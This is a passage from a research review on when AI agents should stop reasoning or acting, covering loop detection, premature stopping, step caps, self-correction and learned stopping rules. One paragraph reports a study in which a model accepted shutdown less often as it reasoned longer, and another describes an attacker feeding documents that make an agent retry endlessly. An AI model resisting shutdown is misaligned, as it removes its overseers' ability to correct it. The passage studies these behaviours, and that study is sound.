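Hou and colleagues point out that developers may leave out the limits that popular toolkits offer, switch them off, or put them where they don't cover the part that repeats. In the Bisheng code, for example, a break command exits only an inner loop, not the outer loop that calls the model.

IAL-Scan reads source code without running it. It translates programs written with eight agent toolkits into a common description of their model calls, tools, limits and exits. It then traces the paths by which the output of one step can cause the same steps to run again, and checks whether a limit covers each path. The halting problem doesn't prevent this check, because IAL-Scan only looks for a limit that would force every run to end.

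The researchers scanned 6,549 repositories of agent software. Their program reported 74 possible loops, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, fewer than one project in a hundred. A run could go on indefinitely in any of these 68 loops, but the scan doesn't show how often that happened. Hou and colleagues also consider an attacker who can't change the code but might trigger a loop deliberately by giving the agent a document or request that keeps causing retries.

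This kind of scan also misses most of the ways an agent can run on too long. Of the loops the program reported, 92% were confirmed as real, but that figure doesn't measure how many real loops it missed. It analyses only Python files, so it would miss a loop written in another language. It also deliberately excludes agents that keep working without making progress when nothing in the code reveals it. For example, an agent with a limit of 200 turns that finishes at turn 20 and then rereads its files 180 times has no infinite loop for the scan to find. The scan would also miss Laguna's long lags, because its harness had a step limit.

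### Stopping just short of the goal

An agent that can't see the final tests can also stop too early, for much the same reason that it checks too much. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks, such as reproducing a scientific result or repairing a broken data-processing program. Each run had a limit of about 90 minutes. The graders scored parts of each task separately and combined the scores into a reward between 0 and 1. A run counted as solved at 0.95 or above.

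The researchers classified the endings of 660 unsolved runs, and in 124 of them the agent chose to stop. In 14 of those 124, the reward was already at least 0.75. The researchers call these 14 endings *false finishes* because the agent had done most of the work but stopped as if the task were complete. One model stopped at a reward of 0.92. Seven models stopped between 0.80 and 0.87 on the same legal task, each with about 20 minutes left.

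Half of the false finishes therefore came from a single task, which makes them weak evidence of a widespread habit. The benchmark also makes this mistake easy. The tests that agents can see cover file formats and a few simple examples, while most of the reward depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, such as missing values or rotated images. An agent that passed every visible test had reason to be fairly confident. But it also had 20 minutes left and no penalty for using them, so it should have tried some harder inputs of its own.

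Most of the agents that chose to stop weren't close to finishing. The other 110 had a reward below 0.75. The average for Kimi K2.6 was only 0.11, while Kimi K2.7 Code, a newer model from the same company, averaged 0.51 when it stopped early.

But in 518 of the 660 unsolved runs on this benchmark, or 79%, the agent was still working when its time ran out, so stopping early wasn't the main reason for failure. Those runs weren't close to finished, with average rewards between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated exploration and checking used up some of the time. We can't tell just from how the runs ended which agents were stuck and which would have succeeded with another hour.

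### Giving up with most of the budget left

Larger tasks can make some models stop much earlier. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated business jobs, such as arranging travel bookings or publishing a set of linked documents. A scripted program first completed each job to prove it was possible, and the agent could then make somewhat more tool calls than the program had. The 1,050 jobs came in five sizes, measured by the amount of text in the program's tool calls and their results, from at most about 64,000 tokens to about a million.

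Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 78.6% of the smallest jobs but 8.1% of the largest. When it ended a job itself and failed, it had a median of 18.1% of its allowance left on the smallest jobs and 96.1% on the largest. In the median failed run on the largest jobs, it met 1.2% of the goals.

Those runs had no realistic chance of success. The allowance was at most one and a half times the number of calls the scripted program made, so an agent that used 3.9% of it made at most about 6% as many calls as the program. Successful agents typically needed about 10% more calls than the program did.

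OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also stopped earlier as jobs got larger, though less drastically. In failed runs, the median share of its allowance left unused rose from 8.7% to 53.9%. In one job that required publishing 81 pages, it submitted its final answer after completing 11 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls. When the harness prompted it to confirm that it wanted to end the entire task, it confirmed without doing any more work.

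The risk of wasted effort doesn't justify these endings, because unused calls had no value to the agent and the scripted program had shown that every job could be done. Abandoning a job can be rational when it is likely to fail and continuing would use up something valuable. The instructions did allow an agent to end an incomplete job if it reported accurately what was left. An agent may therefore have known that it was giving up, unlike one that makes a false finish because it thinks the work is done.

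Across the five models, early quitting became common as the jobs grew. Among the failed runs that agents ended themselves on the smallest jobs, 2.4% had met less than a quarter of the goals with more than half the allowance left. On the largest jobs, that share was 54.0%. Even so, xAI's Grok 4.6 completed 52.4% of the largest jobs. In one successful run, it made 3,571 tool calls, 170 of which produced errors, and completed all 256 bookings.

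The harness may matter as much as the model. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same 50 finance jobs in two different harnesses. It completed 9 of them (18%) in the harness used for the main experiment, and 42 (84%) in OpenAI's Codex, where it never ran out of calls. The number of jobs that ended in a failed answer fell from 38 to 8.

This shows that one can't measure a model's tendency to stop early without considering the software around it. It doesn't show which part of the software made the difference, because Codex gave the model a more direct way to use the tools, reached the model by a different route and shortened long records in its own way, all at once. Some of the improvement probably had little to do with stopping. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol met 86% to 94% of the individual goals in finance jobs but often failed the requirements for the job as a whole, so it had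 usually done most of the work before it failed.

### When the cap ends a useful run

In other cases the agent would have continued productively, but a cap stopped it. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a web browser on 200 tasks across several live websites. One task was to make a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons in New York whose official profiles confirm that they do a certain operation. Another model graded each requirement separately, and a task counted as perfect only if the agent met them all.

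With a cap of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly. With a cap of 200, it completed 76.5%. The gains didn't fade as the cap rose:

| Steps allowed | Tasks completed perfectly |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

A run of 100 steps cost about $2.50 and took about half an hour. Allowing a second hundred steps raised the chance of a perfect result by 32 percentage points. If later steps cost the same as earlier ones, this added at most $2.50 per task, or about $7.80 for each additional perfect result. The extra steps are worth allowing if a perfect result is worth more than that to the user. The original cap of 100 was set without taking this into account.

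The same increase did not help a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-9B. On 76 hard tasks, it had completed one perfectly by step 100 and no more by step 200, while Opus rose from about 10% to 65%. Only about a tenth of Qwen's runs reached the higher cap. In many of its failures, it switched back and forth between browser tabs without completing any part of the task.

Although extending the cap helped, Opus sometimes used its steps poorly. With the lower cap, 12 of its runs received no credit, and in 6 of those it gathered information until the cap ended the run, without producing the document the user had asked for. Some runs still failed this way with 200 steps. In one, it used 140 steps to compare hotel rates for a birthday weekend in New York and never wrote the trip plan. That run was too short overall because much of the research was excessive and left too few steps for writing the plan.

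GPT-5.4, by contrast, often failed by stopping too soon. In 4 of its 7 runs that received no credit, it wrote a detailed and correct plan of which pages to visit, then ended the run after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser at all. Raising the cap from 100 to 200 couldn't have helped those runs.

### How training changes persistence

The length of a model's training examples can affect how long the model persists. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate records of a stronger model completing tasks on the command line. They made four versions that differed only in how much of each record they kept, from about the first 4,000 tokens to about the first 16,000. A short cutoff removes the later parts of the work, where the stronger model might recover from a mistake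 or check its results.

They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench:

| Tokens kept from each record | Training time | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 hours | 78 | 61 |
| 8,000 | 22 hours | 97 | 72 |
| 12,000 | 35 hours | 111 | 82 |
| 16,000 | 51 hours | 110 | 83 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that training on the shortest records made the model stop too early and training on the longest made it persist too long, with the best balance at 12,000 tokens. Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens barely changed the number of successes, but the average successful run grew from 10.8 turns to 12.7. Among runs that had to recover from an error, the average grew from 12.6 to 15.1.

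The evidence for stopping too early is stronger than the evidence for persisting too long. The model trained on the shortest records recovered from far fewer errors. In longer successful runs, the model may have wasted steps or kept going through harder recoveries, so Dang and colleagues describe the results at 16,000 tokens as "consistent with over-persistence". They also studied only one small model.

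Their explanation for the limit is that longer records show the model more of the late stages of a task, but those stages vary more. Most attempts look fairly similar after five commands, but by fifty each has its own mistakes and half-finished files, so the model has fewer comparable examples to learn from.

Dang and colleagues got better results by choosing the longer examples more carefully. They first trained the model on short excerpts, then added only those continuations to which the partly trained model already assigned high probability. With records of up to 16,000 tokens, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. Using half of the long data still gave 122 and cut training time by 23%. However, they don't show that the model learned to detect when more work would be useless. Making every example longer may just make a model work longer on every task, including those where it should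 stop.

### Why no single cap corrects both mistakes

These agents judge badly when to stop, sometimes running too long and sometimes stopping too soon. A cap on calls can correct only the first error. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 172 calls with its publishing job unfinished, and a cap could only have made it stop sooner.

Even for agents that run on, a step cap low enough to remove most of the lag would also prevent many successes. On the Python tasks, Laguna's median first correct patch came at step 38, so a cap there would end about half of its successful runs before they produced a correct patch. A cap at step 95, its median stopping point, would prevent far fewer successes but would not shorten the lag in about half of the successful runs.

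Setting a separate cap for each task doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues did this in SkillHorizon, with the unusual advantage of knowing from a scripted program how many calls each task required. Their agents still gave up after using a small part of the calls they were allowed.

Setting a minimum number of steps to prevent early quitting can make an agent run too long, and the agent can still leave its task unfinished. GPT-6 Luna usually had a correct patch by step 9 and stopped soon afterwards. A minimum of 100 steps would force it to take about 90 more, each with some chance of breaking the fix. An agent that had stopped working on an 81-page publishing job could meet the same minimum by opening one page 100 times.

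## Can more thinking make the result worse?

Some coding agents produced a correct patch, kept working and broke it. Thinking more can also lead a perfectly rational agent to a worse decision, but only through bad luck. Leaving aside the time and resources used, such an agent can never expect another computation to make its decision worse. A language model has no such guarantee, because it can't always ignore what it has just produced.

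### Why a rational agent can't expect to lose

Suppose an agent would choose option A if it stopped now, but does one more computation first. It could resolve to choose A whatever the result. That plan is worth exactly as much as choosing A now, because the agent's present estimate of A equals the average of the estimates it expects to have afterwards. But the agent is also free to switch, and it switches only if the result makes another option look better than A. Deciding after the computation is therefore at least as good, on average, as deciding before it. In terms of B, the value of the best option given the results so far,

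E[B(h′)] ≥ B(h)

Tuisov proves this for any computation whose result the agent can use to update its probabilities, so the VOC is never negative, ignoring the time and other resources the computation uses.

A single simulation can still mislead the agent. In the simulation example, suppose the new method works only 30% of the time, and the agent would have taken the familiar method, worth 0.5, without a simulation. The simulation has a 30% chance of succeeding and making the agent switch to the worse method, which loses 0.2, so simulating lowers the average outcome by 0.06. The agent accepts that risk because it considers every success rate equally likely, and on that assumption the gains from good methods outweigh the losses from bad ones. If nearly all new methods were bad, its beliefs would be wrong and simulating would lower its average outcome.

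### What a language model can't set aside

The proof also assumes that the agent can still make its old choice and can compare it fairly with the new one. A language model produces each token from everything in its context, including its own earlier reasoning. Even if the model is told to disregard a mistaken paragraph, that paragraph stays in the context and can still influence the answer.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) describes a model answering a counting question about a picture of bricks. The model reaches the correct answer, 6, but keeps reasoning, wrongly decides that two bricks are missing on the right, and changes its answer to 5. Its arithmetic after the mistake is consistent. A rational agent would have weighed the new observation against the evidence for 6, but the model just replaced its answer.

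Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, express the difference in two formulas. Let V(old) be the value of what the agent would have done without the extra computation, and V(new) the value of what the computation recommends. If the agent can recognise and keep the better of the two, the computation is worth

E[max(V(new), V(old))] − V(old)

which can't be negative. If the agent always follows the recommendation, the computation is worth

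E[V(new)] − V(old)

This is negative whenever the recommendations are worse on average than what the agent would have done anyway.

### Repairing answers and breaking them

Suppose a model can review its answer any number of times, and each review corrects 30% of wrong answers but breaks 10% of right ones. If an answer is 80% likely to be right, the probability that it is right and stays right after a review is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that it is wrong and gets corrected is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The review therefore lowers the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 78%.

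In general, if p is the probability that the current answer is right, one more round changes it by

0.3(1 − p) − 0.1p

This is positive only while p is below 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Above that, the model has so few wrong answers left to repair that it breaks more than it fixes. Even if computation is free, the agent should stop once its confidence passes 75%. Further rounds wouldn't make up the loss, because they only bring the probability closer to 75%:

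| Chance of being right at the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 66% | 69.6% |
| 80% | 78% | 76.8% | 76.1% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this pattern in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it with eight models on eight datasets. In each round, the model saw the question and its previous answer. The researchers measured the repair and breakage rates in one round and used them in a formula that closely predicted accuracy over five rounds. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still approached the same level.

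The models tested were old, such as GPT-4 Turbo. A better reviewer should continue until it is more confident. For example, one that repaired 60% of wrong answers and broke only 1% of right ones should continue until it was about 98% sure. The rule also requires accurate confidence. With the original rates, an agent that believes it is 80% likely to be right will stop, but if its real chance is 60%, another round would have raised that to 66%.

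### Keeping the earlier answer

A harness can avoid much of this damage by saving the old answer before each round. In the example, after one round, the old and new answers are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 14%. Only the old answer is right in 8% of cases, and only the new one in 6%. A checker that always picked the right answer when there was one would raise the agent's accuracy from 78% to 86%. Yang and colleagues show that with a perfect checker, accuracy keeps climbing towards 100%.

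The extra thinking helps only if the agent chooses between the old and new answers somewhat better than a coin toss would. Let q be the chance that it picks the right answer when exactly one of the two is right. The agent is then right with probability 0.72 + 0.14q, which exceeds the original 80% only if q is above about 57%. A coin toss would give 79%. If the agent knows its judgment is no better than a coin toss, it can keep the old answer and stay at 80%. The classical result then holds again, because the agent can ignore the extra computation.

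For code, the harness can save each version of the files, and a good test suite can help choose between them. Asking the same model to choose within the same conversation is riskier, because the reasoning that led to any mistake is still in its context. A new model run that sees only the two answers avoids that problem, although it may miss the same errors as the first.

### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

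In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one task, they told models that you have an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits you have, which is always two.

The researchers asked each model for a certain amount of reasoning in some tests. In others, they left the length to the model, collected five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. When the question included irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. With irrelevant code, its accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers asked for more reasoning. When there were five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in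 its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier with the irrelevant mathematics. The models' written reasoning identifies the simple answer and then returns to the distractions.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without examples, as Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which predict grades less well. Giving it a few examples of students with known grades largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues also tested whether models objected to being shut down. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being shut down fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose slightly. Most of their other safety tests showed no clear trend.

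These tasks were designed to expose the problem. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models kept their high accuracy however long they reasoned. Results are also harder to interpret when models chose their own reasoning length, because a model may reason longer when it is already confused. On logic puzzles, longer responses were consistently less accurate when models chose the length, but results were mixed when researchers set it.

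The same caution applies to comparisons across questions. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted responses to mathematics problems by length and reports that DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time at moderate lengths but only 44.4% of the time in its longest tenth of responses. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy in the longest tenth was only a few points below its best. Harder problems usually take longer, so even R1's steep drop doesn't show that cutting its reasoning short would have helped.

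Caldarella and colleagues cut single responses off after every step, made the model answer, and checked whether it had been right at some point before ending up wrong. Qwen3 got 58.3% of the problems right in a 2025 mathematics competition, but would have got 91.7% if someone had stopped it at its first correct answer. Closing that gap would require the answer key. On multiple-choice questions, some early correct answers may be lucky guesses. A model that guessed afresh among four options at ten points would pick the right one at least once 94% of the time. But guessing can't explain every lost answer, since models lost correct answers more often on questions without options.

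A simple early-stopping rule didn't recover the losses. Caldarella and colleagues stopped each of five models once its answer had stayed the same for several steps. The responses became much shorter, but average accuracy fell from 66.5% to between 63% and 64%.

### What happens with stronger models

Current models usually do better with more effort, at least on difficult agent tasks. *Argo-Bench* (2026) scored models on 210 data tasks of the kind companies face. The GPT-6 and Claude models it tested at several levels improved at every step up in reasoning effort. These are some of the average scores:

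| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | Not offered |

Results on other tasks are less consistent. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gave agents 25 minutes to debug a neural network. On nine problems, Gemini 4 Neon scored 37% at medium effort and 25% at extra-high, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 12% at medium to 24% at extra-high. Longer reasoning uses up more of the 25 minutes, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse reasoning. The samples were also small. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 at the same effort scored 18% and 28%, a bigger gap than between any two of that model's effort levels.

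*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models could work out what context-dependent words refer to. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 94.2% at extra-high effort. But Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse at maximum effort than at high effort, and two Gemini models also lost accuracy at one step up in effort.

Sometimes more reasoning barely changes the result. On a visual test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), increasing GPT-5.5's effort from none to extra-high multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 gained nothing from 31 times the spending. The models failed to extract the right information from the image, and reasoning longer about the wrong information didn't help. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) similarly found that the length of reasoning mattered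 mainly on questions a model could answer some of the time, and made little difference on questions that were easy for the model or beyond its ability.

A higher average can also hide losses on particular tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents often solved more tasks at higher effort but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. Chance alone can produce this. Suppose low effort solves each of 100 tasks with probability 0.6, and high effort with probability 0.7. High effort has a better chance on every task, but on average it will fail 18 that low effort solved. Researchers have to run a task many times at each effort level to show that more effort hurts on that task.

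### Reasoning instead of acting

An agent can also think too much by reasoning about its surroundings when it could look at them. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied about 4,000 runs by 19 models on bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each run, without being told whether the fix had worked, and gave it an overthinking score from 0 to 10. Runs scored high when the agent made long plans without carrying them out, took several actions that depended on each other without waiting for results, or quit because it had predicted an outcome instead of checking it. Four experts scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

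Models with higher average overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. Among reasoning models, each extra point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. Smaller models had higher scores and would probably have fixed fewer bugs anyway, so this doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures.

The results also don't show that using more reasoning tokens is harmful. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly lower overthinking score at high effort than at low effort (2.43 against 2.77) and fixed more of the bugs (29.1% against 21.0%). The extra reasoning seems to have made it a little less likely to rely on guesses instead of observations.

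But high effort cost $1,400, compared with $400 for low. Cuadron and colleagues found that running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the run with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3% of the bugs for $800. Choosing from three runs fixed 30.3% for $1,200. Neither method required knowing which fixes worked. Letting o1 at high effort call tools in its built-in format helped more than either method. It fixed 47.7% of the bugs, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05.

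### When uncertainty is a bad guide

Many systems do extra computation only when the model's uncertainty seems high. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty sometimes predicts that extra computation will help and sometimes that it won't. They tested three small models in six environments, including online shopping, fact-checking and a crafting game called Plancraft.

At randomly chosen steps, they copied the environment and compared two actions from the same state: the one the agent would have taken anyway and the one that extra computation recommended. In four of the environments, the extra computation took up to five possible actions, simulated each one five times for three steps, and picked the action with the best average score. The researchers then measured how the benefit correlated with *token entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

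| Environment | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking facts) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

To explain the changes of sign, Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of state. In a *decision-difficult* state, such as choosing between two suitable products, the agent is unsure because it has several workable options, and simulating them can show which is best. In an *intervention-unsuitable* state, such as checking a claim before finding a relevant article, the agent is unsure because it lacks the evidence or understanding it needs, and simulations based on the same poor information don't help.

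Suppose the benefit rises with uncertainty at rate β in decision-difficult states and falls at rate α in unsuitable ones. If a fraction p of the states are unsuitable, the overall correlation is roughly

β − (α + β)p

The correlation changes sign when p, the fraction of states that are unsuitable, equals β/(α + β). With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, that happens at 60%. The correlation is about +0.1 if 40% of the states are unsuitable and about −0.1 if 80% are. The fraction depends on the model as well as the task, because one model may already know a fact that another has to look up.

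An experiment on HotpotQA partly supports this explanation. When Li and colleagues put the correct evidence in the prompt, the correlation rose from −0.04 to +0.31, as expected. But when they restricted the available evidence, the correlation also rose, to +0.12, although it should have fallen.

Their own method, DIAL, learns when extra computation helps from the paired comparisons. It trains a simple *gate*, a rule that decides at each step whether to do the extra computation, using features such as the number of steps taken as well as uncertainty. To test how much the direction mattered, the researchers reversed all the gate's learned weights. These are the success rates with Qwen3-4B:

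| Environment | No extra computation | DIAL | Reversed gate | Always computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 37.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% | 59.8% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 95.2% | 58.2% | 97.0% |
| WebShop | 7.2% | 43.8% | 20.6% | 43.0% |
| Plancraft | 29.8% | 23.3% | 20.5% | 22.8% |

Reversing the gate lowered success by 23 to 37 percentage points in FEVER, HotpotQA and WebShop. The reversed gate did worse than no extra computation in FEVER but better in HotpotQA and WebShop, so Li and colleagues' description of wrong-direction gates as worse than no extra computation holds for only one of the three. Always using extra computation raised success in five of the six environments, so the usual problem was using it at the wrong moments. In WebShop, DIAL did about as well as always computing while using less than half as many tokens.

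Plancraft is the clearest case of harm, and DIAL didn't prevent it, perhaps because it learned from the same three-step simulations that chose the recommended action. The agent's original action was among the candidates, so the recommended action could never score lower than the original in those simulations. The training data could therefore show where extra computation was unlikely to help, but not where following the recommendation would do damage later in the game. The simulations also used the environment's own scores, which an agent working on a real codebase usually doesn't have.

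## When should one line of reasoning or revision be cut off?

One way to discourage unnecessary reasoning is to subtract a penalty for every token from the reward a model receives in training. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, did this with a reward based on the VOC:

reward = ln(chance of the correct answer with the reasoning) − ln(chance without it) − 0.1 × (number of reasoning tokens)

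By this formula, ten more tokens are worthwhile only if they make the correct answer at least 2.7 times as likely. The model wrote four stretches of reasoning for each practice question. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards for that question, trained the original model to imitate them, and went through this cycle five times. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method used 146 reasoning tokens per question, while STaR, a similar method that rewards correct answers but ignores length, used 215 at about the same accuracy. Their method shortened reasoning most on questions that the original model could already answer without reasoning.

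This reward differs from the VOC because of the logarithm. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.1% to 1% gives the same reward as raising it from 10% to 100%, although the second increase adds a hundred times as much accuracy. The reward also depends on knowing the correct answer, so nobody can calculate it during a real task. The trained model tends to reason less where reasoning usually didn't help during training, but it never compares the value of its next tokens with the penalty for generating them, and changing that penalty requires retraining the model.

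Later work has mostly moved the stopping decision out of the model. *MetaCtrl* (2026) argues that training a model both to reason and to regulate its reasoning may disturb the reasoning itself, and uses a separate controller. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) also left the reasoning model unchanged and trained an add-on that decides after each paragraph whether to stop. For its training data, they cut off recorded reasoning after every paragraph, made the model answer immediately and graded the answer. The add-on learned to maximise correctness minus a penalty for each token.

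With a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this shortened the reasoning on school mathematics by 59% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. On hard competition problems, it shortened the reasoning by only 7%. The results were worse for a model that other researchers had already trained to be brief. The setting with the best combined score for length and accuracy halved that model's reasoning on competition problems but lowered its accuracy from 44.4% to 36.9%.

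Many earlier methods stop once the current answer seems likely enough to be right. Ehab and colleagues prove that such a rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best one. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the score and each token subtracts 0.00002. A model has two equally common kinds of unfinished run, and stopping either kind now would give a correct answer 5% of the time. Promising runs reach the right answer after 2,000 more tokens, while hopeless runs, if not stopped, use 50,000 more and still end up wrong. Continuing only the promising runs scores about 0.5 on average. A rule that considers only the current answer can't distinguish the two kinds, so it averages 0.05 if it stops them all or −0.02 if it continues them all.

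### Predicting the outcome separately from the price

How much a token must improve the answer to be worth generating can change because a provider changes its fees, a deadline makes each second more valuable, or one answer matters more to the user than another. Ehab and colleagues trained a new add-on for each such threshold, eight of them for the DeepSeek model. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) avoid this retraining by first predicting what further reasoning would achieve and then deciding whether that justifies the extra tokens.

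Suppose a model's current answer is 60% likely to be right. If the model continues, it will spend 2,000 tokens checking that answer. There is a 30% chance that the check finds a problem. If it does, the current answer is only 20% likely to be right, and the model will spend another 4,000 tokens replacing it with a different one that is 70% likely to be right. If the check finds no problem, the model keeps its answer, which is then 77% likely to be right.

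Letting the model finish raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 75%, a gain of 0.15, and uses 3,200 more tokens on average. At c = 0.00002 per token, those tokens subtract 0.064, so the model should continue. With the same probabilities but c = 0.00005, they subtract 0.16, so it should stop and give the answer it has.

The method, called BELT, estimates four such probabilities:

| Prediction | Event | Probability in the example |
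|---|---|---|
| Now | An answer given now would be right | 60% |
| End | The final answer would be right if nobody interrupted the model | 75% |
| Later | The answer would be right at one or more later stopping points | 81% |
| Same | The final answer would be the same as the current one | 70% |

"Later" is higher than "End" because the model sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

The estimates come from the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each token to predict the next one. A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict something else from those numbers. Ni and colleagues trained theirs on reasoning from mathematics problems, which they had cut off at intervals and graded. They then froze the probe and fitted a simple stopping policy, which gives each prediction a weight and stops when the weighted total is high enough. They chose the weights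 that maximized correctness minus a penalty for tokens used on a set of recorded runs. For a different penalty, one can refit the weights on an ordinary processor or just move the threshold.

The fitted weights make sense. When the penalty per token is small, the policy depends mainly on how long the reasoning already is, and it rarely stops. When the penalty is large, it stops wherever "End" is low compared with "Now", that is, where finishing the reasoning isn't expected to improve the answer.

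These are the average token savings on five sets of mathematics problems from outside the training sources:

| Model | Accuracy allowed to fall by | BELT | OS-Pruner with five add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 points | 41% | 26% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 point | 46% | 45% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0 points | 51% | 46% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 1 point | 54% | 50% |

The 26% figure varied greatly between training runs, so BELT's lead there is uncertain. The savings also come from settings chosen using the test results. When the researchers chose a setting beforehand and allowed a one-point loss, BELT saved 41% to 44% on Qwen3's mathematics problems. BELT has a clearer advantage in training. On OLMo, training its one probe took about 1/55 of the computing time needed to train OS-Pruner's five add-ons.

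Separating the two stages also makes training more stable. When Ni and colleagues trained the same probe directly to maximise correctness minus a penalty for tokens used, it learned either never to stop or always to stop immediately. A policy that almost never stops gets almost no information about the reward for stopping, so training can't correct it. Ehab and colleagues had already encountered this problem and avoided it by starting with a high penalty and gradually lowering it.

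The probe trained on mathematics also worked on programming problems and in two text games, where it controlled how long an agent thought before each action. In ScienceWorld, it removed 85% of the thinking without lowering the score. In ALFWorld, where thinking had raised the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%, the best version cut thinking by about 20% at the same success rate, but the margin of error was nearly as large as the reduction. BELT determines when to stop thinking and take the next action, but not when the whole task is finished or how to divide a budget between steps.

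### Abandoning an attempt

An agent can also stop without answering and pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and stopping this way is worth r. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes abandoning an attempt as soon as its chance of ending in a correct answer falls below r.

If the agent knows this chance exactly, the rule provably does at least as well on average as deciding from the question alone or never abandoning an attempt. But it can do worse than waiting until some fixed later point to decide, because an attempt that looks bad may recover.

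Suppose r is 0.30 and the attempt has a 25% chance of success. Under the rule, the agent quits and gets 0.30. But the next 2,000 tokens will show whether the current approach works. There is a 50% chance that it does, in which case the chance of success rises to 50%. Otherwise it falls to zero. An agent that waits can continue if the approach works and quit if it doesn't, which is worth 0.40 on average. The one-step VOC of waiting is therefore 0.10, while the penalty for the tokens is only 0.04 at c = 0.00002. The rule leaves out this option because it compares quitting now with never quitting. Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule is the best possible only for a model that already reasons as well as any model could.

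In practice the agent has to estimate its chance of success. The researchers trained a small probe on hidden states to predict whether the final answer would be right, and tested it on two small models. On olympiad problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it abandoned 90% of its attempts, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. For a Qwen model, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

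Higher accuracy on the remaining answers doesn't by itself make quitting worthwhile. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would get 16 right without quitting and about six if it abandoned 90. Ignoring token use, quitting that often is worthwhile only if each abandoned problem is worth more than about 11% of a correct answer to whoever takes it over.

The learned estimates ranked attempts well but weren't accurate as probabilities. A user who just wants to abandon the worst 10% of attempts can still set the threshold from past runs. With thresholds set this way, the share abandoned came within about 1.2 percentage points of the target. The inaccuracy is a problem for a user who knows that a human expert's help is worth 0.3 and wants to quit at exactly that point. Adding random errors to the estimates made the results gradually worse, and more so on olympiad problems than on school mathematics.

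### Checking for missing information before starting

Some attempts are hopeless from the start. If an agent has no access to a calendar, no amount of reasoning will let it send an invitation, so the VOC of more reasoning is zero. Asking for access could be worth a great deal. Unlu (2026), in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, sorts requests into four kinds according to what would make them solvable. With a table of gross and net revenue for the first three quarters, the kinds look like this:

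| Request | What is missing | Right response |
|---|---|---|
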